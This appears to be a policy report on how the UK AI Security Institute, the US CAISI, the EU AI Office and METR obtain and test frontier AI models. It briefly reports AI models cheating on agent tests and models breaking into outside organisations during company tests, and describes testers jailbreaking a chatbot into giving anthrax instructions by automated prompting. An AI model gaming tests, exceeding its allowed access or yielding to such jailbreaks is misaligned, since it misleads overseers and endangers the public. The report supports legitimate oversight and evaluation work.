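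### How a closed model reaches AISI

No British law obliges a developer to let AISI test a model. AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The developer decides when to offer a model and for how long. How much AISI can find out depends heavily on that second decision, as its three planned tiers of testing make clear:

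| Tier | What AISI does | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert testing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert attacks on the model, sometimes studies with human volunteers | Several weeks |

If one tier of tests gives a worrying result, AISI runs the next. AISI called this approach a pilot and an ideal, and it depends on having enough time before release. If a developer allows five days, AISI can run the light tests but can't follow up a surprising result with the elevated ones. That leaves only automated tests, and AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from those alone.

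If a developer leaves a model's safeguards on, AISI may have to bypass them before it can measure the model's underlying abilities. It also attacks safeguards to test their strength.

The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times feature from May 2026, describes four testers attacking a chatbot's safeguards. They asked it for help making anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking advice.

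AISI shares such findings with the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. Developers have a practical reason to cooperate, because skilled attackers test their models without charge. The arrangement also means a developer usually hears about a weakness before the public does, and sometimes the public never learns which model had it. For safety reasons, the newspaper agreed not to name the model in the anthrax test.

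AISI can publish results about named models quickly. It released its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. It also publishes broader results, such as its Frontier AI Trends Report. According to Mint, AISI staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders therefore can't easily learn what the institute asked for and didn't get.

### The interruption of September 2026

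AISI's access to models looked secure in the spring. It was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Reports emerged in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. According to The Indian Express, AISI wrote in a letter it published that month that Anthropic was not giving anyone outside the US access to Mythos 5.1. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name all of them.

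Accounts differ on how widely access was interrupted. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says the Trump administration had blocked access for all testers outside the US. The Indian Express describes a reported request and notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. AISI's letter is the firmest evidence, but it concerns only one model.

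AISI could not test Mythos 5.1, even though it had money, staff and a working relationship with Anthropic, because access also depended on a foreign government. Narayan said he was confident that testing would continue, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Whether AISI is an inspector

The encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* cites an Economist article headlined "Britain is the closest the world has to an AI safety inspector". The case for that description is that AISI sells nothing to developers, employs over 100 technical staff, can draw on secret intelligence and has tested unreleased models from several companies. Its work also appears to improve the models. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find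 a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Developers had their own reasons to strengthen those rules, so AISI deserves only part of the credit.

Unlike an inspector of restaurants or nuclear plants, however, AISI can't enter without an invitation, apply a binding legal standard or order a developer to stop. In *Early lessons*, it wrote that the science was too immature for evaluations to certify a system as safe. It had started to identify capability thresholds, levels of ability that should trigger protective action, but British law doesn't require a developer to act when a model crosses one. In October, Narayan told developers not to release systems they couldn't adequately control, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026), but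 developers could lawfully ignore this appeal.

AISI's dependence on developers' goodwill doesn't seem to have softened its published results. It reported that every system it had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. The dependence is more likely to affect which models AISI receives, and how early, than what it writes about them.

AISI has more influence over its own government. In November 2026 it wrote to Burnham that existing safety techniques had significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he cited the letter before a parliamentary committee and called for an international agreement. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who says the letter and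 a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions got him "truly exercised" about AI. AISI is closer to a technical adviser with good access to models than to an inspector.

### What a UK AI law would change

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government had still not introduced such a bill by December 2025, when LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* criticised the delay. The article proposed banning superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at most valuable tasks) and making AISI the regulator that monitors development and enforces the ban.

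In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with a similar aim, written by the campaign group ControlAI. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill would prohibit superintelligent systems and require monitoring of their "precursors", the resources and inputs that could help someone build one. Someone would have to define precursors and check for them, which could give AISI's tests legal consequences. But it is a private member's bill, and these seldom become law without government support.

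The government's plans are narrower. Narayan has said that it will legislate wherever necessary, and he announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services and their suppliers. The amendments would deal with reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, and ensure that serious incidents can be properly reviewed. They could give AISI better information about failures that have already happened but, as Narayan described them, would not give it a right to test a model before release. The Budget also provided £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, so any new powers of investigation may not go to AISI.

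A law that settled the access question would need to specify which models developers must submit, how long before release, with which safeguards removed, and what happens if they refuse. Companies now show AISI weaknesses partly because it helps to fix them, and they might volunteer less if AISI enforced the law and could fine them or delay a product. Parliament could reduce that problem by giving enforcement to a separate regulator and leaving AISI to do the testing.

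A British law also couldn't guarantee AISI access to American models. Parliament could make testing a condition of sale in the UK, but if the US government told a developer to withhold a model from foreign testers, the developer might launch it later in Britain or not at all. Ministers would then have to choose between waiving the test and leaving British businesses without the newest models. The law would still be an improvement, because developers can currently sell models in Britain that AISI has never been allowed to test.

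## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: a standards agency that tests by agreement

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much the same testing as its British counterpart on about an eighth of the budget. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. CAISI can't order a developer to hand over a model or change one.

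The Biden administration created the center as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, describes it as pro-innovation and pro-science. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Most documents about its work use the older name.

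According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), NIST wants CAISI to lead American testing of commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyse advanced Chinese models, and assess the state of AI progress. NIST also wants it to speed up innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI. Testing and promotion can conflict, because a report that an American model is easy to misuse could make the model harder to sell abroad.

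Congress has never passed a law establishing CAISI, as the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* points out. A secretary of commerce can therefore rename or redirect it by announcement, as Lutnick did.

### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2026. CAISI's share was $10 million, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House asked for NIST's AI work to be fully funded. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received the same amount in each of the two previous years. NIST's budget office uses $11 million, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives an operating budget of $15 million. The higher figures may include money from outside the direct allocation.

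For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress to increase CAISI's funding to $28 million and to cut the laboratory programmes of NIST, its parent agency, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Congress had not settled the budget when Gates and Szakal presented these figures in June. In November, a month into the new fiscal year, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* still put CAISI's allocation at $10 million.

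Others think CAISI needs much more money. The Institute for Progress estimates that the tasks the administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI would cost at least $84 million a year. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has sponsored a bill, H.R. 9363, that would establish CAISI in law and authorize $20 million a year. He believes CAISI needs closer to $100 million, and proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would require. The committee approved the bill unanimously. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress would normally still have to provide the money in a separate spending act.

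CAISI's present budget of $10 million wouldn't cover two runs of the hypothetical evaluation with week-long tasks, at about $5.5 million per model. It also limits staff. NIST's budget presentation gives no headcount, but the America First Policy Institute says federal salaries top out at around $250,000. At that rate, the budget would pay 40 people, with nothing left for pensions, offices or computing. With a staff of 200, the size of the British institute, it would provide $50,000 per person to cover salaries and all other expenses. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites guest researchers and joint projects with nonprofits, which can add to CAISI's own staff.

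### Three directors in one year

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to recruit them for "tours of duty", periods of government service between other jobs. The obvious candidates work for the developers that CAISI tests, which can be awkward, as it was with CAISI's first director of 2026.

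Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was director for only days in April. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him once it realised he had worked there. His successor, Chris Fall, came from government science and MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor, and resigned in July after three months. An official said that everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director while he looked for a permanent one, and still held both jobs in November.

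The White House's concern about Burns had some basis, because an employee who hopes to return to a developer has a reason not to offend it. But a rule against hiring anyone from the industry would exclude many of the people who know how to test its models. The usual, narrower remedy would have been to keep Burns out of decisions about Anthropic.

### How CAISI gets models

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. Later versions of these agreements follow Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). CAISI has since signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint security research.

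According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, CAISI's own scientists examine the unreleased models. As with any closed model, the tests run on machines provided by the developer or its cloud partner. Who pays for the tokens is not public. CAISI could buy enough tokens for an ordinary test, but it would need free or heavily discounted use to run long tasks on every new model.

The agreements are voluntary, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has some leverage over developers because it can restrict their foreign sales. Financial Express reports that in June 2026 the department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic, after a dispute over the company's models and the Pentagon. This leverage could make CAISI's access to models more dependable than its budget would suggest, but political appointees hold the leverage and can use it for purposes other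 than testing.

### What CAISI has published

CAISI's published work in 2025 and 2026 includes tests of named models and advice on how to test. According to NIST, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. DeepSeek releases its weights, so CAISI could test the models without the company's permission or machines. CAISI has the most control over evaluations like these, and a bad result for a Chinese model causes the administration no political trouble.

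NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* covers competitions in which participants devise new attacks on AI models, and ways models cheat on tests of AI agents. NIST AI 800-4 collects practices and difficulties in monitoring AI systems after release. CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase.

In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying data and models without copying them. NIST (2026) says the work will inform voluntary standards. It could help evaluators test models without revealing their questions to developers, but it wouldn't oblige developers to give them access.

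The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking since August why the center no longer released reports on the safety of particular systems. The agreements may still give CAISI access to models, but other evaluators can't check or build on unpublished results. Britain's institute, which also depends on voluntary access, does publish results on named models.

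### The Scale AI arrangement

In February 2025, the agency, then still called the AI Safety Institute, approved Scale AI to test models under criteria the two would write together. Scale AI is a private company that sells training data and evaluation services to developers. A developer could volunteer a model for Scale to test, then choose whether to share the results with the government.

Through the scheme, a small agency could influence many more tests than its staff could run, without paying for the people or computing. The scheme also offered a recognised test to developers too small to attract the institute's attention.

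However, the results are hard to use because developers choose whether to share them. If ten developers have models tested and only the seven with good results share them, the government learns nothing about the three models that most need attention. It can't work out the failure rate either, unless it knows how many tests took place. Requiring Scale to report every test would have fixed this, though fewer developers might then have volunteered.

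Scale also helped to write the test criteria while selling data that developers use to improve their models, so it could in principle sell developers data that would help their models score well. Nothing suggests that it did. The institute co-wrote the criteria, but this would not have prevented such a sale, because the institute controlled neither Scale's other contracts nor the running of the tests.

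In June 2025 Meta, itself a developer, bought 49 per cent of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. A rival would have had good reason to hesitate before giving Scale an unreleased model. No result from the scheme has become public, though developers could have used it privately, since nothing required them to publish. CAISI's subsequent agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for government-led evaluations instead. The arrangement with Scale shows that a government is left with little when it delegates testing without securing the results or a say over who owns the tester. Other companies that developers pay to test their models have related conflicts of interest.

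### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before release. CAISI was already running such tests, but the order brings in agencies with far more resources and concentrates on cybersecurity.

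The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified benchmarks that determine which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Roll Call (2026). The NSA runs the benchmarks. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences before a model's hacking abilities become widely available.

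According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design this voluntary framework, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The assessments can go to developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide whether outsiders see them.

Thirty days would be enough for the British institute's standard tests and perhaps for its most demanding ones. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply. Classified questions also can't pass through an ordinary commercial API, so the developer would presumably have to make the model available on secure government systems, which would require more cooperation.

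CAISI's role is less certain. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists NIST among the agencies that the order directs. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, says the assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. The NSA has its own computers and secret knowledge of cyberattacks, so CAISI may be most useful for its existing relationships with developers and its work on biological and chemical risks.

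An executive order can't appropriate money, and no new funding for CAISI appears to have followed this one. NIST justifies the $28 million request by citing the AI Action Plan, which predates the order. The Associated Press's November account of federal testing doesn't mention the framework, which is weak evidence that the framework had changed little by then.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task* (2026). The announcement followed a voluntary safety accord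 between the White House and AI companies.

According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the task force coordinates policy and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. It is not a research laboratory, and it has no publicly known budget or computing for evaluations.

The change that affects CAISI most is a less formal one, described by two former officials who spoke anonymously to Associated Press. They said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The story doesn't name the office, so it may not be Clayton's. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. That is possible, but by November CAISI had neither a larger allocation nor a permanent director.

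DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton will also run that office until the Senate confirms a new national cyber director. He already coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which has classified benchmarks. Much of the American government's testing could therefore come under one official whose work is largely secret, without a law moving CAISI out of NIST.

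### Setting standards and testing in one agency

The best argument for having one agency both write standards and run tests is that AI testing methods go out of date quickly, and the people who run tests notice first. Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, gave Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the booking is correct, and miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. CAISI based its advice on cheating partly on its own testing. An agency that only wrote standards would have to wait for others to find such problems and agree to share them.

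The argument against having one agency both write standards and test against them is that an agency is a poor judge of compliance with its own methods. If its standard overlooks an ability, its test probably will too, and admitting the error would embarrass the agency. Dependence on developers makes this worse. An agency that can get only black-box access may write a standard that requires nothing more, and every developer could then cite that standard when refusing deeper access.

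The Associated Press describes how a single agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. This combination works partly because the agency can get a car without the manufacturer's consent and anyone can read the results. CAISI can get a model without the developer's consent only if the model is open-weight, and it has stopped publishing its results.

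Splitting CAISI would solve neither problem and would leave two bodies sharing $10 million. The objection about compliance is mostly hypothetical while CAISI's standards are voluntary and it certifies nobody. That objection would become serious under bills that would have CAISI license private auditors, because CAISI would then judge whether others had correctly applied methods it wrote. Until then, publishing its methods and results so that outside evaluators can repeat the tests would strengthen CAISI's independence more than a reorganisation would, at very little cost.

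## The EU AI Office: a regulator that buys in technical help

The EU AI Office can demand access to a closed model, while the British and American institutes can test one only if its developer agrees. The Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it has sought outside contractors to supply some of the expertise and tools it needs to use those powers.

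### The power to evaluate a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives the text of the Office's main power, which is to evaluate AI models after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office may use this power to check whether a model's developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also use it to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, such as help with a biological weapon or loss of human control.

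The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission must state in the request its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, so refusing access could cost far more than any evaluation. Stan also reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 doesn't mention timing, and no case has yet tested this.

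The European Commission set out the details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The access the Commission requests must suit the aims of the evaluation, but it can include the model's weights, the machines that host the model and everything the developer's own employees can access. This is much more than most third-party evaluators get.

The regulation also addresses two problems for evaluators who depend on a developer's API. The Commission can set a minimum throughput, so the developer can't slow a test by capping its traffic. If the hypothetical test of a thousand attempts had to finish in five days, the developer's machines would need to process about 764,000 tokens a minute, and the Commission could write that number into its decision. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which helps keep their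 questions secret.

Neither Article 92 nor the regulation specifies who pays for the tokens. Because the developer must legally provide access, the Commission could argue that the developer should also cover the running cost. A developer might still send a bill, which could be large for an evaluation with very long tasks.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, together with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

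### What developers promise under the Code of Practice

The Commission is unlikely to evaluate every new model itself. For routine testing, it relies mainly on developers to arrange outside evaluations under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance some other way. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

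That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A model is exempt if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code. To qualify, it must score no higher than the older model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the developer must have no reason to expect new kinds of risk. This should exempt many smaller versions of existing models. New flagship models will rarely qualify, since developers usually release them because they can do more.

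A developer can also go ahead without outside tests if it fails to find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

Some exemption of this kind was probably unavoidable, since so few organisations can do the work. But the developer itself decides how much weight to give the extra uncertainty, so a failed search may have little consequence for it. A developer that offers unattractive terms and finds nobody to do the work could still release its model, although the AI Office might later question whether it had looked hard enough.

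The think tank interface recommended a similar rule: developers would need outside assessment by default and could be exempted only after a four-week search for an evaluator. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators. The Code has no accreditation scheme, so developers decide whether an evaluator has the necessary expertise and adequate information security, and is willing to keep commercial secrets.

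Evaluators who do get appointed should receive the following from the developer.

| Resource | What the Code calls for |
|---|---|
| Access | As appropriate, the model's internal activations, raw outputs and chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | As appropriate, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data, test sets and earlier results |
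| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, with at least 20 business days given as suitable for most |
| Compute and support | Budgets for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineering help to find faults that lower the scores |

Twenty business days is four weeks, much longer than the few days some testers described to Axios, but the Code gives the figure as an example, not a minimum. A developer that needs 20 business days to find an evaluator and another 20 for the test would have to start about eight weeks before it wants the results.

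The Code requires "adequate" compute budgets but doesn't give numbers. Before release, each developer must report to the AI Office what access and resources its evaluators received, so the Office can still compare what developers provide. It should be able to see, for example, if one company gives its evaluators four weeks and another gives them four days.

The Code defines an independent external evaluator as one with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. Yet the developer supplies the evaluator's model access and compute, and often its fee. A strict reading would therefore exclude many of the organisations that now do this work. A looser reading would allow a developer to pay for a single evaluation as long as the evaluator could survive without the money, but the Code doesn't limit how much of an evaluator's income may come from one company.

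After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators and can't train on the evaluators' test material without permission. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days. These terms could help a university team with little money more than a grant would, but the developer still decides how many evaluators are enough.

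### Staff, contractors and computers

It isn't clear how many people at the AI Office can run an evaluation, or how much the Office can pay to recruit more. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in their dealings with the Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

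In 2025 the EU AI Office invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety worth €9,080,000 (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, and bidders had until 25 August (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, 2025).

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists six lots, five of which each cover a specific risk, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, values the weapons lot at €1.8 million. Contractors run workshops with the Office to work out how each kind of harm could happen and what level of risk should cause concern. They also build new evaluation tools for the Commission's private use.

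Keeping the tools private should stop the questions from leaking into training data and could let the Office keep using a test after the contract ends. That makes the tender a better purchase than a set of finished reports. But the entire tender is worth €9 million, roughly an eighth of the British institute's planned budget for a single year. Running the hypothetical evaluation with week-long tasks on one model would use about half of the €9 million.

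It is also unclear who won the contracts, and therefore whether the Office has hired firms that sell testing to the same developers, or specialists who depend on those developers for access to unreleased models.

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, has published a model safety framework that developers can copy for free (METR, 2025). METR updated it after the final version of the Code came out, and it includes a section on independent external assessors. The framework makes it easier for developers to comply but doesn't give the Office any testing capacity. Whether METR also provides technical assistance to the Office is unconfirmed.

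Other EU bodies contribute staff and skills. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European systems, according to Stanciuc's *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (2026).

The Commission is also building secure environments for testing the most advanced models (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). In July it announced a related platform whose simulated environments could help banks, hospitals and energy companies learn about their own weaknesses (cash.ch, *Nach US-Blockade*). A secure environment could protect the Commission's test questions and stop a model from attacking outside systems, but testing a closed model there would still require a connection to the developer's machines or a copy of the weights.

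The Office has shown no sign so far of using Europe's public supercomputers for evaluations. Under the July regulation, it might be able to use them even for closed models, because the Commission can request access to the weights. It is unclear whether that includes a right to take a copy. The Commission might not want one, since it would have to protect files that many governments and criminals would like to steal.

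### What the Office has done with its powers

Before August, the Commission depended on AI companies to offer it access to their models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but after four or five meetings with Anthropic it still had no access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A Commission spokesman wouldn't say whether it had formally asked Anthropic for the model.

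The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. Mondaq notes that if the answers are insufficient, the Office can then evaluate the models under Article 92.

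The requests gained importance after OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organisations during tests that summer. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office had found that the documents they volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The questions may be the August requests, since Virkkunen said they covered the same subjects.

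Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the models misbehaved during the companies' own tests, while much of the Act concerns products put on the European market. If a developer took such a dispute to court, it could delay an evaluation for months.

ENISA obtained two of the most capable American models. It received GPT-6 Astra about a week after OpenAI launched it on 3 September. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 the same month, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos and three months after the company agreed in principle to share it. Thirty members of the European Parliament had written to Virkkunen in May to ask for this access.

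The new powers may have encouraged Anthropic to hand over the model, but the Commission hasn't said so. The timing is weak evidence that they did, because Anthropic had agreed before the powers took effect. The developers handed over both models after announcing or launching them, so ENISA's tests couldn't influence the original release decisions.

By early December 2026, the Office had not publicly announced an evaluation under Article 92. Its known enforcement on general-purpose models consisted of requests for documents, which lawyers and policy staff can largely handle. An evaluation would be the first real test of whether the Office has enough technical capacity.

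### Whether contractors still need developers' goodwill

Most organisations that could test models for the Office also rely on developers for fees, free tokens or invitations to test the next model. A contractor that embarrassed a developer in an EU evaluation could lose some of that income or access.

Legal access removes part of the problem. In an Article 92 evaluation, the Commission chooses the expert and sets the terms, and the developer can't end the test because it dislikes the early results. The developer may object that an expert is unqualified or biased, but the objection alone justifies ending the appointment only if it proves this "manifestly and unequivocally".

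The law lets the Commission appoint experts who have contracts with AI developers. When it checks an expert's independence, it must consider any such contracts over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared owners, staff or resources. A strict ban would be simpler, but it might exclude most of the people who know how to do the work.

The check is also backward-looking, while a contractor's main temptation is the prospect of future work. The regulation requires experts to stay independent during their appointment but does not limit their work for the developer afterwards. It is stricter with the outside lawyers and technical advisers whom a developer hires to read the Commission's confidential files. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation. Applying this rule to the experts who test models would be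 a modest improvement, and it would help more if the rule also covered new contracts.

Article 92 doesn't protect the evaluators whom developers appoint under the Code. These evaluators probably do far more of the testing, and a developer that dislikes their findings can choose someone else for its next model. The Code's promise against retaliation covers only evaluators who test a model after release, and it is doubtful whether not inviting an evaluator back would count as retaliation.

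The Office's legal powers can therefore secure the access that a particular evaluation needs, but they don't protect the contractor from losing a developer's business. The Office could reduce that pressure by employing more testers itself, or by offering contracts long and large enough that specialists could afford the loss. A €1.8 million contract might be enough for a small nonprofit for a year or two, but probably not for a company that sells services to every major developer.

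Neither approach would help if the American government withheld a model. Export restrictions in June 2026 cut off all foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for more than two weeks, according to cash.ch. If the White House also asked developers to keep new models from European testers, as it reportedly did with British testers, a developer could face an EU fine for withholding a model or an American penalty for handing it over.

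## METR: donations for staff, free tokens from developers

METR takes no payment from the companies whose models it tests, so it avoids a conflict of interest that the EU AI Office's commercial contractors might have. However, those companies give METR access to unreleased models and a large supply of free tokens, without which much of its work would be impossible.

METR studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. According to METR's *Updates*, it began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and announced in December 2023 that it was becoming a separate organisation.

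| What METR needs | Who supplies it | Could METR replace the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, security, payments to human testers | Donors, with a little government contract income | Yes, if other donors step in |
| Tokens for released models | Developers, free of charge | Yes, by paying for them |
| Unreleased models and hidden chains of thought | Developers, under confidentiality agreements | No |
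| Information about a company's internal use of AI | Developers | No |
| Test software | Largely METR itself | It already owns what it has built |

### What donors pay for

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports a total of about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR.

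METR's 2024 tax return, summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows $13.6 million in contributions, or 99.7 per cent of its revenue, and no income from selling services. METR spent $8.2 million that year, about half of it on pay, and ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at the same rate of spending.

Pay is a large expense because METR competes for staff with the companies it evaluates. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its careers page. The highest salary METR itself paid in 2024 was $243,560, close to the federal pay ceiling that limits CAISI's recruitment.

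Fundraising has since grown much faster than that. In August 2026 METR announced that it had secured around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. That is seven times CAISI's annual allocation, and nearly as much as AISI's original plan of £60 million a year (about $80 million). However, these commitments are promises of future money, which METR may receive over several years.

METR told donors in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. At $15 million a year, the $71 million in new commitments would last almost five years. But METR also plans to investigate incidents and track whether AI systems are speeding up their own development, so it will probably spend the money faster.

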